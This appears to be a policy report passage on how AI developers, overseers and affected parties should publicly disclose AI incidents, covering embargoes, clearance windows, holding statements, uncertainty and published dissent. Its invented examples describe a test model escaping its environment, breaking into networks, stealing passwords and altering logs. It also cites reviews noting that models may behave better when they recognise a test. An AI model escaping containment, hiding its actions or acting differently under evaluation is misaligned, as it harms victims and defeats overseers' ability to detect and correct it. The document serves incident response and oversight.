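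Embargoes also have exceptions, and these matter more for AI. If attackers are already using a flaw, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cuts the 90 days to seven. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days whether or not a fix exists. But its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats an embargo as over once there is evidence of attacks, and tells everyone to publish whatever advice they have. An AI incident has already happened, so it resembles a flaw under attack. A long embargo makes sense only for a capability jump, where the danger may still lie ahead.

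AI has made even short embargoes harder to keep. Stanley (2026), a maintainer of large software projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their private process was "bursting at the seams" under the volume of reports. In the spring of 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributions over a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, The Decoder reports, other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distribution had a fix ready.

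Google's Project Zero is testing a way to announce a flaw early without revealing much about it. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the disclosure deadline expires. According to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the team was still adding entries in November 2026, including several for Apple products with deadlines in January 2027. Google thinks these details are of little use to attackers, but CERT/CC warns in *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* that knowing a flaw exists in a certain component can be enough for a determined person to find it. A holding statement about an AI break-in can avoid this problem by not naming the component.

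### How long others may check the draft

The other parties should see the first speaker's draft before it is published. They have a fixed time to correct it, called the clearance window, after which the speaker publishes even if some of them haven't replied. The window should be long enough to catch errors but short enough that the public doesn't first hear the news from someone else.

As an illustration, suppose that the chance of a leak is 5% in each hour. The chance that the draft stays secret for *n* hours is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of a leak is

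1 − 0.95ⁿ

A four-hour window then carries about a 19% risk that a leak will come out before the statement, and a 12-hour window about 46%. Suppose also that the first draft has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and that each hour of checking removes 30% of the remaining risk.

| Clearance window | Chance of a leak | Chance that a serious error remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% |
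| 1 hour | 5% | 21% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 15% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 7% |
| 8 hours | 34% | 2% |
| 12 hours | 46% | Under 1% |

If a leak and an error do equal damage, the best window is two hours, which has the lowest sum of the two percentages, though four hours is only about one point worse. If an error does twice as much damage as a leak, the best window is five hours, and four is nearly as good. Four hours is therefore a reasonable default on these numbers, but they are invented, and nobody has measured how often draft incident statements leak.

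The number of readers matters as much as the number of hours. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* gives an example in which each party has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking during a case. Ten parties then keep the secret 99% of the time, and a thousand parties only 37% of the time. Some cases are that large, such as the 2021 Log4j flaw, for which CERT/CC notified 1,643 software makers. Suppose each reader of a draft statement has that one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each hour. Fifty readers then produce roughly the 5% hourly risk used above. With ten readers the hourly risk falls to 1%, and the risk over a 12-hour window drops from 46% to about 11%. A developer that wants more time to check its facts should start by sending the draft to fewer people.

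The risk of a leak jumps when a journalist calls, so the window should close at once if the substance of the draft becomes public. CERT/CC advises against punishing suspected leakers, which is sensible here too, because searching for the source would distract the people who have to correct the leaked version. The parties also need someone on duty at all hours. A draft that leaves San Francisco at 6 p.m. reaches London at 2 a.m., and a four-hour window would expire at 6 a.m., before the London office opened.

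### A default rule and its exceptions

For an incident at level 3, a break-in or damage, the precedents point to this order:

1. As soon as a developer has good reason to think that its system was involved, it tells the affected party and the overseer. This needs nobody's approval.
2. Within 24 hours of that moment, the developer publishes a holding statement about what its system did and when. The 24 hours include the four-hour clearance window.
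3. The overseer confirms at the same time that it has a report, when the report arrived and which level applies. If the developer misses its deadline, the overseer publishes this confirmation alone.
4. The affected party may speak about its own systems whenever it likes.

The developer speaks first by default because in many of the 2026 cases nobody else knew enough to say anything useful. The Metropolitan Edison case shows why the developer can't be the only speaker, and Project Zero's experience is the reason for a deadline that expires automatically. For level 2 (outside contact), a one-week deadline would be enough.

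The fourth point needs protection because a developer may offer a victim technical help in return for silence. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan jointly advised software makers not to impose blanket non-disclosure agreements on researchers who report flaws (Sivesind 2026, *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*). Victims of an AI incident should have at least the same freedom.

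| Exception | Who speaks first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The danger continues and the public can do something about it | Whoever can reach the people at risk, usually the overseer | There is no clearance window, and the other parties get the text as it goes out |
| Nobody knows whose system it was | The affected party | It names no suspects. The overseer sends the technical traces to every developer in the protocol, and each must answer within 24 hours |
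| Investigators suspect a crime | The developer, or the affected party if the culprit is unknown | Investigators may ask for specific details to stay out for a fixed period, but not for silence about the incident itself |
| The overseer is itself involved | The developer or the affected party | The overseer involved can't check the draft as an overseer, and another one confirms the report |

The last exception will apply more often than it may seem. An agent could escape from a test that a government institute is running. A government may also be the victim, as Canada apparently was in the attempts on its national archive's website. It can then speak as an affected party, but a different body should confirm that the developer reported on time.

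### The rule applied to Hugging Face

On 16 July nobody knew whose agents had broken in, so under the agreed rules Hugging Face would have spoken first, as it did. It would have left out its two guesses about the type of model, which were both wrong. An overseer would have confirmed the report that day and sent the technical traces to the developers. OpenAI's answer would have been due on 17 July, the day it actually wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer.

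OpenAI might not have found the link by then, since its staff missed it even after the alarm of 19 July. But a direct question about particular servers and times is easier to investigate than an unexplained alarm, so the rule might have saved up to three days.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its statement would have been due on 21 July and would have met the deadline. The rule would also have required the dates of the attack, which OpenAI left out. Hugging Face would have had four hours to query the sentence that seemed to credit OpenAI with detecting the break-in.

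The harder question is whether Hugging Face should have warned the public before 16 July. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face took two days to end the attack after detecting it. An announcement during the attack could have alerted the intruder, who, as far as Hugging Face knew, might have been a person following the news. That reason no longer applied after 13 July, and an announcement then could have let users replace their access tokens three days sooner.

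### Political control and spin

There are valid objections to either party speaking first. If the government does, a president with an election or a trade deal in mind may decide what the public hears. If the developer does, its communications staff choose the facts, as Tesla's did. Changing the order alone doesn't solve the problem.

The default rule deals with this by giving the first speaker no control over what the second says. During the clearance window, the other parties can comment on a draft but can't block it. The White House can object for four hours, but under the protocol the developer still publishes, and the affected party never needs permission to speak. A developer that publishes a flattering account knows that the overseer and the victim have seen the draft and can answer it the same day. The overseer's confirmation should come from a named career official, on the model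 of Denton, and use fixed wording, because a form with three blanks leaves little room for politics.

A shared deadline won't stop a government that is determined to speak first. A president can post at any time, and a company that depends on federal contracts may delay its statement. Pressure on a testing body such as CAISI can be even less visible. But everyone would know that the overseer's confirmation was due at the same hour as the developer's statement, so if it didn't appear, a journalist could ask about it that afternoon without needing a leak.

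## Stating uncertainty and correcting earlier statements

A developer that has to publish within 24 hours will do so before it fully knows what happened, so some of its claims will turn out to be wrong. A holding statement gives the confirmed facts, the unknowns and the time of the next update. Its writers have to mark the claims they are unsure of and have a way to retract claims. The US government did both badly during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and a presidential commission documented its mistakes.

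### How a rough guess became an official figure

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers, then sank two days later. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft paper by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces each official estimate of the leak to its source.

| Date in 2010 | Official figure, barrels a day | Where it came from |
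|---|---|---|
| 23 April | No leak | Underwater robots had checked the wellhead but not the pipe above it |
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, which gave no supporting documents |
| 28 April | Up to 5,000 | A one-page email from a government scientist |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000, possibly 25,000 | A new technical group using three methods |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | The same group, after pooling its experts' ranges |
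| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | The group's work plus pressure readings from the energy secretary's team |
| 2 August | 62,000 at the start, falling to 53,000, each ±10% | Pressure readings taken as BP capped the well |

The figure of 5,000 came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) who had watched the oil leaving the broken pipe. He assumed a hole 40 centimetres wide, a speed of 15 centimetres a second, and a flow that was half oil and half gas:

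π × (0.20 m)² × 0.15 m/s ≈ 0.019 m³/s ≈ 10,200 barrels a day, of which about 5,100 are oil

His note said the oil could be flowing at anywhere from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which gives 2,400 to 10,200 barrels a day, and his calculation left out a second leak. He called his estimate very rough, and he sent it to warn officials that the flow was several times their estimate of 1,000 barrels a day. Two days later Rear Admiral Mary Landry, who led the federal response, told reporters that the output "could be as much as 5,000 barrels". She presented the figure as an upper limit, though he had meant it as a warning that the official estimate was too low. It remained the official estimate for a month.

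Outside scientists made better estimates with less data. On 12 May BP released 30 seconds of video, and within a day three of them had calculated much higher flows, of 10,000 to 50,000 barrels of oil a day if half the flow was oil. BP replied that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. But according to the SEC (2012), BP had internal data showing potential flows of up to 146,000 barrels a day. It still gave investors the figure of 5,000 in three filings, and its executives called higher outside estimates scaremongering. BP paid $525 million to settle the SEC's case. US pollution fines rise with the number of barrels spilled, so BP had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate.

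The people fighting the spill planned for a worst case instead of relying on the official figure. An internal Coast Guard report of 23 April put that worst case at 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. Officials told the public that they were preparing for the worst case but never gave the number. NOAA asked to publish some of its worst-case models, and the White House budget office refused, according to the commission's staff. The staff could not conclude that the low official figures had harmed the clean-up. A later staff paper, quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), suggested that the low figures may have hindered attempts to seal the well. The damage to trust was clearer, as the government had created the impression that it was either "not fully competent" or "not fully candid".

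Replacing the single number with a range did not solve the problem. The 27 May estimate appeared to have an upper limit, but one team's range of 12,000 to 25,000 consisted of its members' *minimum* estimates. Several members had maximums above 50,000, which the group left out because it thought an upper limit would be unreliable. "At least 12,000, and we can't yet give a maximum" would have been shorter and more honest. The 15 June range took its low end from one team and its high end from another. The pressure readings were the better evidence and pointed to about 60,000, but a reader would naturally have guessed a number in the middle of the range.

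Then on 4 August a White House adviser, Carol Browner, announced that more than three-quarters of the oil was "gone". Her figure came from a tool that responders had built to plan the clean-up, and it included oil that had dissolved or dispersed in the water. The tool gave fixed percentages with no ranges and relied on unpublished formulas. Officials called it peer-reviewed, but the scientists they had consulted denied this.

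The August flow estimates have held up fairly well. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (McNutt, Camilli and colleagues, 2012) found that the evidence supported roughly 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day. But in 2015 a federal judge, who also considered BP's lower estimates, put the total release at 4.0 million barrels, which was outside even the government's last official range of 4.9 million, plus or minus 10%.

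### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often leave uncertainty out because they expect people to trust them less if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five tests of this: four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others saw the figure with either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

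The sentence lowered trust much more than the range did. These effects are measured in *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with the range (0.03) and fell a little with the sentence (0.21). On the BBC site, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

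Adding the word "estimated" to a figure did no harm, but only because readers didn't notice the uncertainty. The width of the range also made little difference, probably because readers had nothing to compare it with. A statement therefore has to make clear whether its range is wide.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, found that neither wording lowered trust in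 the source, even for forecasts of deaths. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, found that putting numbers on the uncertainty in UK economic growth figures didn't lower trust in the statistical office.

Telling people that information will change also does not seem to reduce their trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a note that a growth figure was likely to be revised had no effect on trust in its source. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024), a banner saying that search results were changing quickly had no effect on trust in them, but a warning about the reputation of sources reduced trust even in accurate results.

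Older research is less reassuring. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of environmental health risks in which about a third of participants thought a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40% did not think the government was telling the truth. So some readers will react badly to a range, whatever its average effect.

### When the first statement turns out to be wrong

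The experiments above covered only the first statement. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) also tested a later correction in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half were told that it was 60% effective and confidently promised that it would bring infections down. The other half were told that it was "between 50% and 70%" effective and why the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups then read that the best research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%.

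Before the contradiction, the two groups trusted the representative equally. Afterwards trust fell in both, but trust and intention to get vaccinated fell further among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34 for each). The true figure was also outside the range given in the cautious version, so that version limited the loss of trust even though its range was wrong. However, Batteux and colleagues changed several things at once, so the benefit may have come from the explanation or the softer promises rather than the range.

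Admitting uncertainty early can make people less willing to follow official advice. In *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022) gave 596 Americans official advice not to sanitise their mobile phones daily, then reversed it. Half were also told at the start that the supporting study had tested only landlines, which made them less willing to accept the first piece of advice. Among people who hadn't been inclined to clean their phones, 67% of those who knew about the weak evidence said they would accept the new advice, compared with 55% of the others. Among people already inclined to clean them, the figures were 82% and 93%, though that subgroup was small and the difference could be due to chance.

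Public statements should keep facts separate from instructions, as *From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) recommends. A company that is unsure whether an intruder took 200 passwords or 900 can still clearly tell people to change theirs today.

Few studies look at authorities correcting themselves, and the closest good experiment concerns a news outlet. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported a false story about a Canadian who became an executioner for the Islamic State. Some participants later saw the CBC retract the story, some saw an outsider question it, and some saw both or neither.

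| What participants saw later | Still believed the claim | Change in trust in the CBC, four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63% | – |
| An outsider questioning the story | 53% | −0.06 |
| The CBC's own retraction | 19% | −0.11 |

The retraction corrected far more beliefs than the outsider did, though it slightly reduced trust. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the outsider only asked pointed questions while the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short. But journalists and researchers who doubt a company's account are usually in the outsider's position, without the logs to prove it wrong, so they can't be relied on to correct a developer's mistake.

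None of these experiments was about AI, and three differences matter. First, the numbers came from statisticians and health officials, who hadn't caused unemployment or the pandemic. A developer reporting on its own model is closer to BP's position, and readers may see a wide range as evasion. Second, most participants read about at most one revision, while an AI incident can easily produce five. Third, many of the important claims after a break-in are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent reached anyone else, and a range can't answer those. The advantage of numbers over vague words is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. It held in several countries and for contested subjects, including immigration, where people's prior views did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. The exact size of the effect on trust probably won't carry over.

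### A holding statement and its revisions

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a six-part holding statement. In it, developers would separate what they observed from what they infer, give a confidence level for each conclusion, list what is still unknown, give advice, state the severity level and tell the public when to expect the next update.

In the invented example of the February 2027 freight company break-in, the developer discovered the break-in at 9 a.m. on 3 March, so its statement is due by 9 a.m. on 4 March.

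> **Version 1, Thursday 4 March 2027, 8 a.m. Pacific time**
>
> *Confirmed.* On 22 February a model that we were testing left its test environment, broke into a freight company's network and copied staff passwords. We discovered this on 3 March at 9 a.m., stopped the model, and told the company at 3 p.m. We have reported it to the overseer.
>
> *Inferred.* The model copied between 200 and 900 passwords. The range is wide because we have only part of the logs. The model very likely (over 90%) caused the six-hour failure of the company's booking system that day, because the times match. It likely (67% to 90%) entered no other organisation's network. We have checked 3,000 of its 5,000 test runs, chosen at random. These are our own judgements, and the overseer has not yet examined the logs.
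>
> *Unknown.* We do not know whether the model copied customers' data or whether anyone else has the passwords.
>
> *What to do.* The company is contacting the staff concerned. If it contacts you, we advise changing that password today, everywhere you use it. We have no advice for customers yet.
>
> *Severity.* We rate this incident level 3 (break-in or damage). We are preparing for level 4 (public danger) and have not ruled it out.
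>
> *Next update.* We will publish an update on Friday 5 March at 4 p.m. Pacific time, even if we have nothing new.

On 5 March the developer publishes version 2, using the freight company's records. On 10 March it publishes version 3, after checking the remaining test runs. Each new version replaces the text at the same web address, with this log underneath and links to the older versions.

| Version | Earlier wording | New wording | Kind of change | Reason |
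|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 March, 4 p.m. | The model very likely caused the booking failure | The model caused the booking failure | Update: confirmed | The freight company found the model's commands in its server logs |
| 2, 5 March, 4 p.m. | Between 200 and 900 passwords | Between 610 and 640 passwords | Update: narrowed | The developer compared its logs with the company's list of accounts |
| 3, 10 March, 11 a.m. | The model likely entered no other organisation | **Withdrawn.** The model also entered a university's storage account on 23 February | Correction | The developer found the entry in one of the 2,000 unchecked runs on 9 March and told the university that day |

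### Numbers, words and whose confidence

The sample uses ranges for quantities, and for yes-or-no claims it uses probability terms with percentages attached. The percentages are necessary because even official bodies use "likely" differently. The UN's climate panel uses it for a probability of at least 66%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. A protocol should define two or three such terms and require the percentage beside each use, since few readers will look for a glossary.

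The withdrawn claim was not careless. Suppose that one of the 5,000 runs had reached another organisation. A random check of 3,000 would have missed it 40% of the time. Someone who had thought such a run as likely as not would therefore, after a clean check, still put the chance of one at

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

That leaves a 71% chance that the model had gone nowhere else, so "likely" was the right word, though claims described that way should still turn out to be wrong quite often. Giving the number of runs checked lets readers work out that chance. Admiral Landry's statement of 23 April 2010 that no oil was leaking rested on a similarly partial search, but her audience could not have known that.

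There is still a good case for listing such a claim among the unknowns. A reassuring claim that turns out to be wrong does more damage than an alarming one, because people may have relaxed their guard in the meantime. A cautious protocol could require a reassuring claim to be "very likely" true before anyone publishes it. Under that rule, the developer would have written on 4 March that it didn't know whether the model had gone elsewhere.

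Each party should also state its own confidence level and say what evidence it has seen. The developer may have the logs, while the overseer has its own tests of the model or reports from other victims that it can't share. Averaging their views would repeat the mistake of 15 June 2010, when a single range hid the fact that the team with the better measurements favoured the top of it. An overseer that has read only the developer's summary should say so, because its agreement adds almost no evidence.

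Developers can also avoid being wrong by giving ranges so wide that almost any finding would fit, such as "between none and 10,000 passwords". One check is to count, once a year, how many claims labelled "likely" turned out to be true. If nearly all did, the developer has been hedging more than it needed to, and if only half did, it has been overconfident.

### Corrections, updates and silent edits

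A change to a public statement is a correction if the earlier statement was wrong about the time it described, or if it was literally true but led a reasonable reader to a false conclusion. Any other change is an update. The narrower password count is an update because it falls within the first range, but a count of 1,400 would have been a correction because it is outside that range. The test doesn't consider whether anyone was at fault, which should make it easier for a company's lawyers to accept the word "correction".

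During the BP oil spill, the estimated flow rose from 5,000 to at least 12,000 barrels a day because the first estimate was wrong, and later fell from 62,000 to 53,000 because the flow itself had decreased. *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well*, released by the Department of the Interior in August 2010, says that the teams had "continually updated and refined" their estimates. That phrase does not tell readers that the original figure was too low by a factor of ten.

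In the CBC experiment, admitting the error reduced trust in the broadcaster slightly more than having an outsider question the story did. An organisation that cared only about its reputation might therefore edit silently, even though more than three-quarters of the people a retraction would have corrected would go on believing something false. So the parties should agree on the revision log before an incident, when nobody yet has an error to hide.

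None of these studies tested silent edits directly. The argument against them is that they don't reach people who have already read the page, as with Hugging Face's July edit about Modal, and that anyone who discovers one has reason to wonder what else has changed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) points out that changes to a public account aren't themselves evidence of failure, provided that the organisation dates and explains them.

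A log on a web page reaches only people who return to it. A correction should therefore also go to everyone who was sent the earlier version, including the overseer, the affected parties and any journalists on the mailing list. It should appear in the same channel as the original claim. If the chief executive made the claim on social media, the chief executive should withdraw it there. Spelling corrections don't need a log entry, but any change to a date, number, name or piece of advice does.

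Frequent revisions can make an organisation look as though it doesn't know what it is doing, as Japan's regulator found when it kept raising its rating of the Fukushima accident. Fixed update times help by letting a developer publish several small changes together instead of one every few hours. Changes to advice, however, shouldn't wait for the next update. If customers of the freight company turn out to need new passwords too, they should hear at once, and the log entry can follow.

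## Publishing disagreement between developer and overseer

When a developer and an overseer draw different conclusions from the same evidence, they can negotiate a text that both will sign or publish the disagreement in a dissent note, a signed passage, published with the joint statement, describing where one party disagrees. A revision log doesn't cover this case because it records changes to one party's account.

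### The case for one voice

People in danger need one instruction. A security manager who gets conflicting instructions about whether to disconnect a hospital's network will probably follow whichever is less trouble, which usually means waiting.

Public disagreement also helps anyone who profits from doubt. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. A developer that disliked an overseer's finding could likewise hire a sympathetic evaluator to dissent from it, and journalists would report that experts were divided.

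Having to agree on a statement may also improve it, because the parties have to show each other their evidence and argue over it. They can skip that argument if each can publish its own version. People also argue less openly when they expect the public to read what they said. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members of the committee that sets US interest rates became less likely to voice disagreement in discussion after the committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay.

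### The case for visible dissent

Readers can learn something from an overseer's signature on a statement only if the overseer could have refused to sign and readers would have heard about its disagreement.

Dissenters are also sometimes right about the most important question. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He threatened to take his name off the commission's report unless it included his account of these estimates, and the commission printed it as an appendix. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

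If an overseer signs a reassuring statement against its own judgement and the statement turns out to be wrong, people will discount the overseer's next warning, even when that warning is sound.

The arguments for a single message and for publishing disagreement usually apply to different parts of a statement. A hospital's security manager needs one set of instructions, but nobody needs a single explanation of why a model left its test environment. A protocol can therefore require the developer and overseer to give the same advice while letting them differ in public about causes, severity and the quality of the evidence. If they can't agree on the advice, the overseer's version should go out, and the developer can put its objection in a note.

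### What a shared veto does to a text

Suppose that a developer, an overseer and an evaluator are drafting a joint statement, and each can strike out any sentence.

| Party | Strongest sentence it would sign |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | The model knew it had left the test and tried to hide what it did |
| Overseer | The model left the test and altered some of its logs |
| Developer | The model left the test |

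All three can sign only the last sentence, so the joint statement will say only that the model left the test. The evaluator could refuse to sign anything so weak, but then there would be no statement, and the developer would be harmed least by that. A veto is therefore more useful to a party that wants to say less.

A joint statement loses more of its content as more parties have to sign it. If each party independently has an 80% chance of accepting a given sentence, three parties will all accept it 51% of the time and five parties 33% of the time. Objections overlap in practice, since everyone may have the same legal worry, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. But vague sentences are more likely to be accepted than specific ones, and readers can't see what was removed.

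Governments approve the UN climate panel's report summaries line by line. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly about one section of a summary. He wrote that governments would approve it only without the text that any one of them found uncomfortable, which was about three-quarters of the section. The full chapter stayed public, so anyone could check what the summary had left out. A joint statement about an AI incident usually has no fuller public document to check it against.

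### What readers can infer from an agreed text

Suppose that an evaluator disagrees with the developer in 20% of cases. When they agree, they publish an agreed text 90% of the time. When they disagree, they still manage to publish one 60% of the time, by leaving out the disputed part. In the remaining cases they publish nothing. Out of 100 cases:

| | Agreed text | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
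| Evaluator agrees | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Evaluator disagrees | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

In an invented example of 100 cases, the developer and overseer disagree in 20. They publish an agreed text in 84 cases, 12 of which hide a disagreement, and publish nothing in the other 16, 8 of which involve one. The chance of a disagreement is therefore 1 in 5 before a reader sees anything and 1 in 7 after they see an agreed text, so the text gives them very little information. When the parties publish nothing, the chance is 1 in 2. The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because the parties publish similar-looking texts whether or not they agree.

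The honest parties pay for this too. In the 72 cases where evaluator and developer really do agree, readers have no way to tell.

A right to attach a dissent note helps only to the extent that dissenters use it. If they use it half the time, six of the 12 disputed texts will carry a note, and six of the 78 texts without one, or 1 in 13, will also be disputed. A duty to attach a note removes this uncertainty, provided that everyone complies and that the duty also covers cases where the parties can't agree on any text. If it doesn't cover those cases, there is still a 1 in 2 chance that the absence of a text reflects a disagreement.

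### Institutions that already publish dissent

Central banks routinely publish disagreement. The Bank of England releases minutes with each interest rate decision, showing how each of the nine people who set the rate voted. In August 2025 they split three ways and had to vote twice before cutting the rate by five votes to four. In 2005 the majority outvoted the governor, and the Bank carried on as usual. The US Federal Reserve names the dissenters in the statement announcing its decision and says what each would have preferred. In July 2025 it named two governors who had wanted a cut when the majority held rates steady.

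These votes provide information that the decision alone does not. Gerlach-Kristen (2004) found that splits on the Bank of England's committee helped to predict its later rate changes. But central bankers have an easier task than AI developers and overseers, because they argue about a single number, see the same data, and accept that the majority decides.

Scientific advisers are closer to the AI case, because the government they advise may not follow their advice. On 21 September 2020 SAGE, the UK's scientific advisory group for emergencies, listed measures against COVID-19 for the government to consider immediately, including a short lockdown. The government chose milder ones. The public found out three weeks later, on 12 October, when the minutes came out hours after the prime minister had announced a different plan. That was a long delay in a fast-growing epidemic. The minutes also gave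 the group's shared view without showing which members held which opinion.

Accident investigators have the most developed rules for publishing disagreement. Board members at the NTSB may attach their own statements to its reports. Under the international rules for air accidents, other countries involved in an investigation get 60 days to comment on a draft. The investigators must then amend the report or, if the commenting country asks, append its comments.

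Ethiopia's investigators followed this rule badly after the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019. Their final report, published in December 2022, linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB published the current ones itself. Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault for the failure of a sensor on the aircraft, while the NTSB thought that something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. People who read only the official report would hardly have known about this dispute. Both sides had an interest in which explanation was accepted, because the airline was Ethiopian and the aircraft American.

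### How audiences take expert disagreement

Research gives some support to the view that developers and overseers should speak with one voice. In Gustafson and Rice's (2020) review of experiments on uncertainty in science communication, stated margins of error mostly did no harm, which matches the experiments on numerical ranges. Disagreement among experts had bad effects more often than any other kind of uncertainty.

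Some of those effects may spread to subjects that aren't in dispute. Nagler and colleagues (2022) found that Americans who were shown conflicting health stories were later less receptive to unrelated health campaigns on which experts agreed. A public that sees developers and overseers repeatedly disagree might also pay less attention to a warning that both support.

On the other hand, visible agreement achieves less than officials may hope. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments that told people about a scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. The messages raised people's estimates of how much scientists agreed by about half a standard deviation, but raised people's own belief in the facts by only about a tenth. A later test in 27 countries (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for climate change, and no increase in support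 for public action.

In a US survey by Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), respondents with less education tended to attribute expert disputes to incompetence. Those who thought they knew the subject well suspected bias, and the most educated were most likely to blame the difficulty of the question. A dissent note that gives its reason, for example that the developer and overseer have seen different logs, leaves less room for readers to suspect incompetence or bias.

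Court rulings may be a better comparison than science, since judges, like overseers, have to answer for official decisions. Salamone (2014) found that on prominent issues, a published dissent could make people who disliked a US Supreme Court ruling more willing to accept it, apparently because they saw that someone had argued their side.

Most of these studies tested disagreements between neutral experts, and none tested one between a developer and its overseer. Readers may react differently when one side caused the incident. People expect inspectors to find fault with companies, so an inspector who never does may worry them more than one who does.

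### Clauses for a protocol

The parties can turn these devices into rules that they accept before they have anything to disagree about.

1. **A declared position.** Each party signs a joint statement with one of four phrases: "agrees", "agrees with the conclusion but not with the evidence given for it", "disagrees", or "has not seen enough to say". If the parties can't settle on a text, each publishes its phrase anyway.
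2. **The right to a dissent note.** Any party may attach up to 150 words in its own name, and must do so if it chooses the second or third phrase.
3. **Equal prominence.** The note appears on the same page as the statement, above any background material, and goes out through the same channels. No headline may call the statement "joint" or "agreed" without mentioning the note.
4. **No veto.** The others may correct facts and ask for the removal of a specific secret, such as an unpatched flaw. They may not change a conclusion. The note marks each removal, and its writer may say whether the missing detail matters.
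5. **A deadline.** Notes are due when the four-hour clearance window closes. A party that needs longer chooses "has not seen enough to say" and publishes its position with the next scheduled update. Nobody can hold up the statement by promising a note.

Only the final positions are public. Drafts and comments stay private, because the American transcripts suggest that people stop arguing when they expect an audience.

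In the invented break-in at the freight company, the developer rated the incident level 3 on 4 March, after checking 3,000 of the model's 5,000 test runs. The overseer might have attached this:

> *The overseer disagrees with the severity rating.* We would rate this incident level 4 (public danger) until the developer has checked the other 2,000 runs, because the model may have left programs running in other organisations' systems. We have read the developer's summary but not its logs. We agree with the advice above to change your password today if the company contacts you.

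The note takes about 15 seconds to read. It gives the reason, lists the evidence the overseer has seen, and does not change the advice. When the developer found the model's entry into a university's storage account on 9 March, readers would already have known that someone had considered this possible.

Dissent notes could become a formality. An overseer might attach a cautious one to every statement to protect itself, and readers would learn to skip them. An annual count of how often each party dissented and how often later evidence supported the dissent would show whether that was happening.

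### The terms for METR and Redwood Research

AI evaluators already publish disagreements with developers. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and listed its main objection under "Areas of disagreement". It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and wrote that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

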